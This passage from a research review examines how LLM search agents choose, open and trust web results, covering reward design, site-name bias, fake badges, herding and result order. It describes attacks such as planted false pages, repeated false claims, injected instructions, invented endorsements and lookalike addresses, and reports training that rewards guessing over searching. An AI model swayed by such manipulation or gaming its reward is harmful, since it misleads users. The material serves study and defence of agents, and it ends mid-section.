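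Even occasional borrowing gives a page some influence over what the agent sees next. Suppose a page praises one feature of a filter, calling it by a name that only the manufacturer uses. If the agent adds that name to its next query, the results will come mostly from the manufacturer and its resellers, even though none of their pages ranked well for the hiker's original question. Neither log study tested this with hostile pages. A direct test would replace one result, keep everything else the same and compare the agent's next queries.

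### Training a model to search

Developers can train search behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In Search-R1, a widely used method, an attempt scores 1 if its final answer matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The program doesn't score the searches, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct answer found through careful research. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) identifies this as a weakness and gives correct answers extra reward for the evidence they cite.

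InForage, the method that Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, derived from foraging theory, also scores the search:

*R* = β^max(0, *T* − 2) × (answer score + α × coverage)

The answer score rewards a correct final answer. Coverage is the share of a listed set of good pages that the agent has retrieved by the end, so it rewards finding evidence even if the answer is wrong. *T* is the number of steps. The shortest search takes two steps, one to search and one to answer, and each step beyond that multiplies the reward by β. Qian and Liu set α to 0.2 and β to 0.95, so a correct answer counts for five times as much as complete evidence, and each extra step reduces the reward by 5 per cent.

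Suppose two agents search before answering a question that has four listed pages. One searches once and finds one of the pages, while the other searches five times and finds all four.

| Search | Steps | Coverage | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 25% | 1 × (1 + 0.05) = 1.05 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Long | 6 | 100% | 0.815 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.98 | 0.815 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

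If both agents are right, the short search gets the higher reward. The long search is worthwhile only if it makes a correct answer sufficiently more likely. If the long search is right nine times in ten, its average reward is 0.90, and the short search gets more than that only if it is right at least 85 per cent of the time. This is close to the logic of the marginal value theorem, since an agent should continue only while another step adds more to the reward than it takes away. An extra search that only confirms a correct answer lowers the reward, unless it also finds enough of the listed pages to make up for the 5 per cent.

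To build the training data, annotators browsed from page to page and recorded 500 chains of connected claims. GPT-4o then imitated the process to produce 20,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and the addresses of the supporting pages. The pages dated from the first three months of 2025, so that the model was less likely to already know the answers. Qian and Liu first trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to imitate written examples of good searches, and then applied the reward. They also used questions from two older datasets, but had no record of good searches for these and could not score coverage or length.

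Across eight sets of questions, InForage answered 41.0 per cent correctly on average, compared with 35.6 per cent for the best version of Search-R1 and 26.5 per cent for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. One of the eight sets was Qian and Liu's own, built in the same way as the training data. Without it, the lead over Search-R1 shrinks from 5.4 points to 4.1. InForage also had extra training examples, so the lead can't be attributed to the reward alone. Removing the coverage reward lowered scores on every set, which suggests that this reward helps. Removing the penalty for length lowered them too, except on Qian and Liu's own questions, where long searches may be necessary.

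Other comparisons have found mixed results from rewarding the search as well as the answer. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained models with four methods on the same 9,000 questions. Rewarding only the answer gave the best average in three of five settings. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, found overall gains from rewarding intermediate steps, but the effect depended on what they rewarded and which step received the credit.

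The documents mattered more than the method in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The standard copy of Wikipedia lacked pages needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions, and adding them raised scores by 2 to 6 points. Without those pages, Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of the 3,321 correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. For 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training rewarded some searches that could not have found the evidence. A model trained this way can learn to score better without learning to search better. On 2,000 further questions, three of the four trained models found a smaller share of the supporting documents than their untrained counterparts, though one fell short by only half a point.

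### Can training teach an agent when to leave?

The clearest test of this used simulated foragers, not language models. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained agents to collect apples from two patches in a simple video game. The longer an agent stayed in a patch, the less it earned per step. Under the marginal value theorem, the best stay for this reward curve is about 24 steps when the patches are three squares apart and about 40 when they are nine apart.

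An agent that learned to predict its surroundings and plan ahead stayed for close to the best length of time, though it tended to stay slightly too long. An agent that learned only by trial and error, using the PPO algorithm, overstayed far more, and on average it stayed longest where the best stay was shortest. A third agent failed to learn the task.

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) offers a possible explanation. To leave at the right time, an agent has to compare the reward it is getting now with what it could get over a much longer period. It also has to try leaving at many different times to learn which works best. Search agents face the same difficulties when their only reward comes after the final answer.

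Qian and Liu also used PPO, but InForage doesn't necessarily overstay. Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune their agents' settings, and a language model has already learned a good deal about searching before this training begins. Still, their result shows that rewarding an agent for efficient foraging doesn't guarantee that it will learn to forage efficiently.

### What clean training leaves out

InForage's coverage score depends on someone already knowing which pages are good. Qian and Liu filtered their web pages for quality, wrote questions from the claims on them and rewarded the model for finding those pages again. They describe no deliberately deceptive pages in training. An irrelevant page could waste a step, but the model had little opportunity to learn that an ideal-looking page can be false. In terms of the forged-page model, InForage was trained with a share of forgeries close to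 zero.

Some training includes bad search results. *ZeroSearch* (2025) replaces the search engine with a language model that writes either useful or noisy documents, and it increases the share of noisy ones as training continues. This may teach an agent to cope with unhelpful text, but the noisy documents aren't designed to argue convincingly for a particular wrong answer.

There is little evidence that current training teaches models to judge sources. In *From Search to Decision*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how training affects information seeking. They found progress in judging whether a passage supports a claim and whether there is enough evidence to answer, but noted that those evaluations don't establish whether sources are reliable. In *DeepStress* (2026), researchers made sources look progressively less trustworthy, and the Search-R1 agent still answered 78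 to 80 per cent of questions correctly at every level of apparent trustworthiness. The agent seems to have used the documents in much the same way however unreliable they looked.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, took questions that an agent had answered correctly and added paraphrased copies of one false claim to the Wikipedia passages it searched, leaving the original evidence in place. One copy made Search-R1 switch to the false answer on 48 per cent of those questions, and eight copies on 66 per cent. With eight copies, the model Search-R1 was trained from switched on 61 per cent, so training on clean data made the problem somewhat worse but didn't create it.

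The copies worked largely by making agents stop searching early. Search-R1 normally averaged 2.5 searches per question, but only 1.9 when there were eight copies of a claim, whether the claim was true or false. Another agent, which Yang and colleagues trained in a similar way, switched its answer on 34 per cent of questions when it had retrieved the original evidence and on 82 per cent when it hadn't. Some of that gap may arise because evidence is easier to find for easier questions, but it still suggests that searching longer could prevent many of these errors.

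Training on answers alone also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. When Yang and colleagues removed the evidence, an untrained model declined to answer 47 per cent of the time. After 100 steps of this training, it declined only 3 to 14 per cent of the time. The scoring explains why. If a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, even a wild guess is worth making. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses λ points, and that the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering then earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than the zero for declining only when

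*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right.

Their own training method, EchoSpec, uses a penalty of this kind and includes both false and true claims in the same wording, so the model can't learn to recognise falsehoods by their style and has to look for the original evidence. After this training, eight false copies changed 29 to 31 per cent of previously correct answers, compared with 58 to 73 per cent for the other models and agents they tested. However, the trained agents still reached the original evidence only about a quarter of the time when there were eight copies.

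Training against planted instructions can also help. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), an adversary inserts instructions into simulated web pages and adapts as the agent improves. When tested against an attacker that was not used in training, the trained agent completed 33.6 per cent more tasks than the original model. The training did not cover false claims.

EchoSpec deals with false claims, but its search tool puts the top three passages directly into the agent's context. The agent learns when to search again, but it gets no practice using titles or snippets to decide which pages to open.

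## Do source names and popularity counts decide which result an agent picks?

A search result usually shows which site a page comes from, and sometimes how popular or well rated its subject is. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the site matters by giving 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for research papers. The agent searched the live web, received up to ten results with titles, snippets and URLs, and selected every result it considered worth showing the user.

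The agent could search again, but it could not open a page. The experiment therefore measures picking, the agent's final choice from cues alone, and not the separate decision to open a page to find out more.

### Comparing sites fairly

An agent may pick Walmart's products more often than eBay's simply because they fit the requests better or rank higher. To rule out the first explanation, Song and colleagues broke each request into requirements, such as a material or a price limit. A separate model labelled which requirements each result met, using only the title and snippet with site names removed. The model's labels matched those of human judges 85 to 89 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans' labels matched each other. The researchers compared results from different sites only if they were in the same list and met exactly the same requirements.

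To rule out the effect of rank, they showed the agent each list repeatedly, moving every result by one place each time, until each had been in every position. They could then compare how the agent treated an Amazon product and a Walmart product when each was in third place.

If the agent selected only one of the two, that site won. If it selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie. A simple win rate would depend on which rivals a site happened to meet, so the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which rates competitors who have faced different opponents. Each site has a strength *w*, and when site A meets site B,

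P(A wins) : P(B wins) : P(tie) = *w*(A) : *w*(B) : ν√(*w*(A) × *w*(B))

Here ν (nu) sets how common ties are. The researchers found the strengths that best fitted all the comparisons. A site's preference score is its chance of beating an average site (strength 1) minus its chance of losing to it. If a site has a strength of 4 and ν is 2.5, its wins, losses and ties are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 5. The site wins 40 per cent of the time and loses 10 per cent, so its score is +30 points.

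### Which sites win

Song and colleagues first looked at the four most frequent sites for each kind of request. In 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site, the model showed a statistically significant preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models mostly preferred and avoided the same sites.

| Site | Type of request | Range of scores across 12 models |
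|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 to +25 |
| Booking.com | Places to stay | +6 to +21 |
| Expedia | Places to stay | −21 to −3 |
| Facebook | Places to stay | −52 to −19 |
| GitHub Pages | Research papers | +8 to +17 |
| Medium | Research papers | −26 to −5 |

Some of these preferences are easy to justify, since a Facebook post can be a poor place to book a room even if it mentions everything a guest asked for. But the type of site doesn't explain why all 12 models preferred Walmart and only two preferred Target, since both are general retailers.

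The figure of 110 out of 144 would be misleading if applied to the whole web, because preferences are easiest to detect for sites that appear often. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, had a significant preference for or against only 22 of the 110 shopping sites with enough data to rate.

These scores also affect where an attacker might publish. Reddit and YouTube, the most frequent sites in the ChatGPT and Grok logs, had negative scores with every model for all three kinds of request. A planted post on either site might easily appear in an agent's search results, but the agent might then pick a different result. GitHub Pages, where anyone can publish too, had a positive score with every model.

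To test whether a site's name could outweigh a better match, the researchers compared pairs of results that met the same requirements, except that the better result also met one more. They counted only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent selected the worse one 68 per cent of the time (the median across models and kinds of request). With the sites reversed, it did so 2 per cent of the time. When neither site was preferred or avoided, the figure was 19 per cent.

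An avoided site usually hurt a better result more than a preferred site helped a worse one. The researchers used the same runs to classify the sites and to count how often worse results beat better ones. This may exaggerate the gap, because a few unusually attractive results could affect both the classifications and the counts.

### Hiding and swapping the address

Matched results can still differ in ways that the list of requirements misses. Walmart, for example, may write better product descriptions. To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues showed 11 of the models the same lists again, first with addresses and site names hidden, then with the addresses restored, and finally with the names in the text restored too. Restoring both raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the address alone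 accounted for over 80 per cent of the change.

The researchers then gave each model two matched results, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the web addresses but kept the titles and snippets the same. Models were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to pick a product when it had the preferred address, depending on the model. The difference was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 3 to 24 points for places to stay. For three models, the difference for places to stay could have been due to chance.

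*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with news. The researchers gave models three articles about each of 3,855 events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Larger models generally had stronger preferences between sources than smaller ones, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove the effect.

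Agents also favour some tools over others. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, in *BiasBusters* (2025), studied groups of equivalent online services. They measured how far a model's choices were from an even split, averaging over every order of the list. For example, if a model chose three equivalent weather services 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, about 27 per cent of its choices would have to change to make the split even. Song and colleagues summarise the finding as a systematic bias linked to both the provider and the tool's position.

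### How a name becomes a shortcut

A model can learn to favour a site even if its training never rewards that directly. Song and colleagues showed this by training three small models to choose the better of two products, meaning the one that met one more requirement. They replaced the real site names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto's name was on the better product in 80 per cent of the 5,000 pairs in one version of the training, 50 per cent in another and 20 per cent in a third.

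The researchers then tested the models on pairs of products that met the same requirements. Models trained on the 80 per cent version chose the favoured site 70 to 75 per cent of the time, those trained on the even version about half the time, and those trained on the 20 per cent version 25 to 29 per cent of the time. This training could also strengthen or reverse the models' existing preference for Amazon, and the even version largely removed it.

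This shows that training can produce such a preference, but not that today's preferences arose this way. It also suggests that if a site's pages were good when developers collected the training data, a model could keep favouring the site after attackers started publishing there.

### Unfamiliar and invented names

New names are often at a disadvantage. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked four models to rank five product pages. The same page ranked lower with an invented brand name than with its real one, even though the facts about the product were identical. Rewriting the page in styles meant to appeal to AI systems made almost no difference to its rank, so neither an honest newcomer nor an attacker with an unknown brand would gain much from polishing a page this way.

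An invented source name can still help if it sounds official. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, attributed to fictional sources. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The experiment measured which fact a model accepted, not which result it picked, but an agent could plausibly use such names in the same way when choosing among search results.

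Attackers might also sway an agent by imitating a real source's name. Khan and colleagues found that when models preferred an outlet by name, they usually also preferred its web address or social media handle if the spelling was similar. When the spelling differed, the preference could disappear. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when it saw the name, but in only 53 per cent when it saw the handle @apfactcheck. If models recognise sources by their spelling, they might give a lookalike address some of the preference they give the original. Khan and colleagues raise this risk but did not test it with fake addresses.

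### Ratings and badges

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 models chose between two products in an online shop. Both product pages were already open in separate tabs, so the agents didn't have to decide what to open. The researchers sometimes added a line below a product's title, such as a claim that it was a best seller. Thirty people chose between the same pairs.

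| Cue | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | +5 | +62 | +47 |
| Lower price | +9 | +25 | +33 |
| Added line | +10 | +13 | +37 |
| Added line, with ratings and prices equal | not tested | +53 | +56 |

The numbers are the percentage points each cue added to a product's chance of being chosen. For 15 of the 17 models, a higher rating added at least 20 points. The most effective added line was an invented claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. A dishonest seller could invent one just as easily.

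These figures make agents look far more gullible than people, but part of the gap may arise because a model chooses more consistently than a group of people. Under the choice rule from foraging theory, a product with a small advantage of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of being chosen when the noise τ is 1, and a 99 per cent chance when τ is 0.02. Thirty people with different tastes are more like the first case, and one model with its randomness turned down is more like the second. A weak preference can therefore have a large effect when the products are otherwise equal. GPT-5 fits this pattern, since the added line had a large effect only when ratings and prices were equal. Consistency may also explain part of the effect of the address swaps, but it is a weaker explanation for the 68 per cent result, because there the agent gave up a requirement.

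### Following the crowd

A popularity count can grow simply because agents respond to it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this using only the lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent looked at the titles, chose four songs to read and then decided which of those to recommend. In some runs, agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Each of these runs had 720 agents, one after another. For each of 13 models, the researchers did eight such runs with the titles in random order and eight with the most recommended songs first, then compared the results with those from agents that saw no counts.

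They measured how far the counts shifted the recommendations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), summed over all songs

Here *q* is a song's share of recommendations without counts, and *p* is its share with them. A song that rises from 10 to 40 per cent contributes 0.4 × ln 4, or about 0.55, to the divergence. With the titles in random order, the average divergence was about nine times as large as in Music Lab, a well-known experiment with people, and about four times as large when the most popular songs came first.

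Early choices had lasting effects. When popular songs were listed first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later agents' recommendations better than the songs' independent appeal (their appeal when no counts were shown) did, for all 13 models. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, later recommendations had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 agents and 0.118 with independent appeal. In the human experiment, choices moved closer to independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 runs, but the models' choices did not do so consistently. More capable models followed the crowd less, and all the models followed it less when they could read 12 songs instead of four.

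People also strongly favoured songs near the top of the list when the order was random and no counts were shown, while most models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people are less able to consider the whole list. Some of the human herding when popular songs came first may therefore have been a preference for the top of the list, so people and models may differ more in their response to popularity itself than it appears. Models may not choose as evenly in web search, where rank usually carries information.

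The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to different songs and decided whether to download them. The counts were also genuine, so the experiment doesn't show how many fake recommendations an attacker would need. But if the first 30 choices can steer hundreds of later ones, a few fake recommendations at the start might be enough.

### Is it reasonable to trust a known name?

A source's name can be evidence of its quality. Song and colleagues found that, among the sites each model saw most often, those whose results met more of the requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78. Monaco and colleagues note that established brands often have better quality control. Models can also take a source's expertise into account. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97 per cent of comparisons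 for electronics but only 51 per cent for groceries.

A sensible agent should combine this evidence with what the snippet shows:

odds that A is better = odds from the names × odds from the snippets

Suppose products from site A turn out better than similar ones from site B four times in five, so the site names alone give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. If the snippets favour B's product by 2 to 1, the combined odds still favour A by 2 to 1, so the agent should pick A even though its snippet looks worse.

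This could explain some of the 68 per cent result. The judge counted a requirement as met only if the title or snippet showed it, so the "worse" product may have met requirements that neither mentioned. In one example from Song and colleagues, neither product's snippet gave a price, and the agent picked Walmart's product because Walmart was likely to charge less than $50.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding the same suitable price to both products. If the agents were using the name only to guess the price, they should have chosen each product about equally often. The preference weakened in all five models tested, but they still picked the preferred site's product 59 to 94 per cent of the time, down from 69 to 96 per cent. Guessing the price explains only part of the preference. Agents may also have been guessing about delivery or returns, which the experiment did not control.

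Other results are harder to defend as a use of evidence. Khan and colleagues found that models could treat a source differently depending on whether it was described by its age or by the equivalent founding year. Some models favoured sources with more followers, while others favoured sources with fewer. In the shopping experiment, large gaps in ratings or price had little more effect than small ones, though a careful buyer would usually give large gaps more weight.

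Popularity counts are good evidence when people choose independently, but they become weaker as people copy each other. If 30 agents judge a song for themselves and 470 copy them, the count reaches 500 but reflects only 30 independent judgments. An agent that treats all 500 as independent will be much too confident.

The defence also depends on how easily someone can fake the cue. An attacker cannot normally publish at Walmart's address without Walmart's cooperation, but can write "best seller" on any page they control. Trusting an address is therefore more reasonable than trusting a badge, though the address is weaker evidence about a page if the site lets outsiders publish there.

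### Picking a result and opening it

An agent with good reason to prefer a known site may still do better to open an unknown site's page before choosing. Suppose a known shop sells a water filter worth 7 out of 10 to the hiker, and an unknown site lists one that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. The unknown filter is worth 6 on average, so an agent that has to pick from the list should choose the known one. But if opening the unknown page would reveal the filter's true value, the agent would switch to it half the time and otherwise keep the known filter, for an average of (10 + 7)/2, or 8.5. That is 1.5 points better than choosing the known filter from the list, so opening the page is worthwhile if the downside of doing so is less than 1.5 points.

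The agents in the experiment by Song and colleagues could not open pages. If they could, a preference for known sites might matter less, because they could check a missing price, or more, if they never opened pages from unfamiliar sites. The music experiment comes closer to testing what agents choose to open, because agents chose song titles before reading the lyrics. But they saw the popularity counts again when deciding what to recommend, and the main results combine the two decisions. Xiao and Yu let agents choose which documents to open, but they varied the agents' starting conditions rather than the names of the sources.

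## How do result order, earlier work and a suggested answer change what an agent opens?

An agent's circumstances can affect which of two pages it reads, even when both come from equally trusted sites. Xiao and Yu tested three circumstances: the order of the results, the work already in the agent's context, and an answer suggested by the user. They generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents, and ran ten models in them. Because the people and events were invented, the models could not know the answers from training. The program that wrote the documents also labelled them, so the researchers could tell whether evidence for the right answer appeared in the results, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent concluded.

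In one world, the agent is asked who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, two name Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The agent's first search returns one document naming each candidate and one irrelevant document. The document naming Morrow comes first and the one naming Ashdown second in one trial, and the paired trial changes only this order by swapping them. The agent has three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents. In a logged trial with the Morrow document first, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened both and answered that the sources conflicted.

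### Which result comes first

Because the two trials differ only in order, the effect of order is a simple difference:

effect = P(wrong answer | wrong document first) − P(wrong answer | right document first)

The effect ranged from 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models where Xiao and Yu detected one, with about 200 worlds per model. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In the table below, the third and fourth columns cover trials with the wrong document first, and the last column covers both orders.

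| Model | Effect of order (points) | Right document left unopened | Wrong answer after opening it | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 10% | 66% of 181 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 4% | 69% of 193 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 21% | 22% of 159 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 1% | 41% of 198 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 71% | 0% of 58 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 12% | 12% of 175 | 64% |
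| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 5% | 16% of 190 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 18% | 34% of 165 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 4% | 4% of 192 | 89% |

Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43 per cent of the 142 trials in which it did not open the right document, and in none of the 58 trials in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer two times in three.

So the page listed first can have an advantage in two ways. The agent may stop before it opens a rival page, or it may read both and side with the first. The chain of exposure leaves out the harm done when the rival goes unopened, because it follows only the planted page.

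The second kind of error, refusing to choose, seems more reasonable given the budget of three calls. An agent that uses them on one search and both documents has read one source for each candidate and has no calls left to break the tie. Five of the nine models refused to choose in more than 40 per cent of trials. Xiao and Yu count a refusal as not adopting the wrong answer, so order appears to have little effect on a model that rarely chooses. GLM-5 chose an answer in only 17 trials when the wrong document came first and 27 when the right one did. The published rates imply that it was wrong in at least 15 of the 17 and at most two of the 27.

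The documents also had a median length of only 17 or 18 words, and the snippets often contained the answer, so opening a document added little. A real page might give the agent more reasons to reject a false claim, or it might make the claim more persuasive.

Result order seems to affect Opus 5 much more when the budget is tight. In an earlier version of the test, agents could exceed the limit by sending several calls at once, and order shifted Opus 5's answers by 7 points. When every call counted toward the limit, the shift was 36 points. The shift for MiniMax M2.5 was nearly the same in both versions, at 45 and 44 points.

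### Does order matter when the agent has all the evidence?

Xiao and Yu also put all five relevant documents in the prompt and gave the agent no search tool. Order then had a detectable effect on only one of the ten models, Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. This suggests that agents are more sensitive to order when they have to search, but the two setups also differ in other ways. With all five documents in the prompt, the agent sees three sources for the right answer and two against it, and it can read the full texts without having to open them. The researchers also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each trial.

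The test that found "no detectable effect" counted only wrong answers, so order could still have changed how often the models answered correctly. GLM-5 answered correctly in 73 of 200 trials when a right document came first and in 60 when a wrong one did. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 141 and 125. Most of the other answers were refusals, so order may have affected how willing these models were to commit to an answer.

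Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of acting on partial evidence in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*. They gave agents the same six documents in different orders and withheld another that the agents needed and could find by searching. When agents had to choose their next step after only two documents had arrived, changing the order altered which documents they went on to retrieve by 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points more than rerunning the same order did. When agents saw all six documents before deciding, order had little effect. The early difference persisted in one test that allowed a second search, where the total set of documents retrieved still varied with order by 10.4 points among agents that had decided early, compared with 2.4 among those that had waited.

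Many harnesses fetch several pages at once and let the model continue as each one loads. Someone who wants to influence the model's next query might therefore benefit from a page that loads quickly, though Ren and colleagues did not test this.

Order also had little effect in a study of which pages an agent cited when it already had their text. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded a GPT-5.4 agent whose search tool returned up to 10,000 characters of each page. The agent cited 85.1 per cent of the pages it first saw in first place and 42.8 per cent of those it first saw in fifth. They then replayed the recorded searches, swapping two pages that supported the same fact. The higher place raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main test and made no difference in a separate check. Some swaps moved pages by fewer places than first to fifth, but much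 of the original gap probably arose because search engines put better pages at the top.

### First place in larger collections

In more realistic searches, first place is valuable but far from decisive. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total and added one false article at the top of the agent's first result list. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent. It was allowed up to 100 rounds of searching but averaged only 6.6 tool calls with the false article and 6.5 without it. A small group of people using the same search tool still answered 93 per cent of questions correctly. Shah and Ozgur added an article instead of moving one, and tested only the top place, so their result shows how much harm a well-placed false article can do but not how much of that harm depends on its place.

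In a test by Ye and colleagues, a planted page did worst when it was listed first. They put the page, backed by supporting pages, first, fifth or tenth in a list shown to GPT-5.1. On shopping questions, the agent opened the page in the first round 50 per cent of the time when it was listed first, 61 per cent when it was fifth and 60 per cent when it was tenth. The agent also recommended the product least often when the page was first. The pattern was similar on a second set of questions.

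Agents can also leave a good page unread when it ranks first. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, placed a page containing the answer at the top of the agent's first result list. Their two agents then opened a source that settled the question in 36 to 46 per cent of runs, up from 8 to 32 per cent without that placement. In a separate comparison, searches that showed 20 results instead of five returned more of the right pages, but agents opened them no more often. These results suggest that planted pages may also go unread, and that ranking good pages higher may be only a limited defence against them.

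*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that result order changes the balance of what agents read. The researchers took 200 questions from systematic reviews and scored each study from −1 to 1 by which side it supported and how strongly. Two models searched the same studies, with either supporting or opposing ones listed first. The average score of the studies they opened differed by 0.24 between the two orders, about an eighth of the scale. The measure leaves out the direction of the difference, so it also includes chance variation between runs.

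Position probably matters more in very long lists. It made little difference to most models in the music experiment, which had 48 titles, but *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favored early options more strongly as lists became very long (up to 160 options).

Based on these results, first place is most useful to an attacker when the agent has few calls left and finds about as much evidence for the claim as against it. For example, the hiker's agent might see one page that gives a filter's weight as 60 grams and another that gives it as 300. If the agent has to answer then, its answer could depend on which page came first.

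### Staying with a dead end

An efficient searcher doesn't stay in a poor patch just because it has already spent effort there. Xiao and Yu started agents in a poor patch to test whether they would leave.

In one of these worlds, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A trail of four documents leads from the event to a visiting delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, who was the curator, and finally to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail starts from the organising committee and ends at a company unrelated to the question. Before the agent began, the researchers put ten searches along this second trail into its context, with the results the search tool would have returned. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. The researchers counted it as having switched trails if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the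 first trail.

A long context could impair an agent whatever it contained, so other trials began with ten searches of similar length about unrelated people, or with no history. If *p*(0), *p*(N) and *p*(D) are the switching rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history, then

*p*(0) − *p*(D) = [*p*(0) − *p*(N)] + [*p*(N) − *p*(D)]

The first bracket is the effect of having any history, and the second is the effect of the dead end itself. Qwen3-Next switched in 100 per cent of trials with no history, 87 per cent with a neutral one and 23.5 per cent with a dead end. Having a history accounted for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounted for the other 63.5. Most of the drop appeared after two dead-end steps. The neutral history had no effect on the other eight models tested. The dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them and had no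 effect on MiniMax M2.5.

Most of these agents therefore left the poor patch most of the time. Qwen3-Next was the serious exception, though two things partly explain its behaviour. Each search on the dead-end trail turned up a new name or document, so the patch did not look empty, much like the long site described earlier, on which an attacker spaces out minor details to keep a searcher from leaving. The prompt also told agents to continue from where they had left off, and only the dead-end history gave them a trail to continue. This measure covers only where agents searched, not whether they answered correctly.

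Xiao and Yu described identical work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in switching for any model. Agents therefore do not seem to persist to protect their own investment, which is often why people persist with a failing project.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, reached a different conclusion. They collected 245 cases in which the search results were clearly irrelevant and the right move was to search again. Almost all the models they tested were roughly 15 to 30 per cent better at rejecting the results when the results were presented as outside information than when they followed the model's own search. But this comparison changed the layout of the context as well as whose search it was. A model that sees a recorded search followed by its results may take the usual next step and open a page. Xiao and Yu kept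 the layout the same and changed only the description, so layout could explain the disagreement.

Agents can also get stuck on a guess when no experimenter has interfered. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes a question on which Claude Opus 4.7 kept issuing queries about Ichiran, a candidate answer it could not match to the original clues. GPT-5.5 would drop such a guess and return to the clues.

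Deleting failed actions from an agent's history has had mixed results. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents succeeded 40.1 per cent of the time when their history contained no failed actions and 6.7 per cent when failures made up at least 40 per cent of it. Harder tasks produce more failures, which explains some of the gap, but deleting the failed steps also improved results. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models that call tools made exact repeats of a failed call 2.6 times as often when the call was deleted before they retried, which put them back in the position in which they had made the mistake.

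An attacker can't normally write ten searches into an agent's context, but can try to influence what its early searches return. Xiao and Yu simulated an extreme version of this by making the first five searches favour the dead-end trail. Many agents stopped within those five searches. Only 12.5 per cent of Qwen3-Next's trials reached a sixth, compared with 58.5 per cent for both GPT-5.6 models and 99.5 per cent for Opus 5. Agents that continued usually switched trails, although Haiku 4.5 did so only about half the time. An attacker who controls a group of high-ranked pages may find it easier to make an agent stop early than to keep it on a false trail for long.

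### When the user suggests a wrong answer

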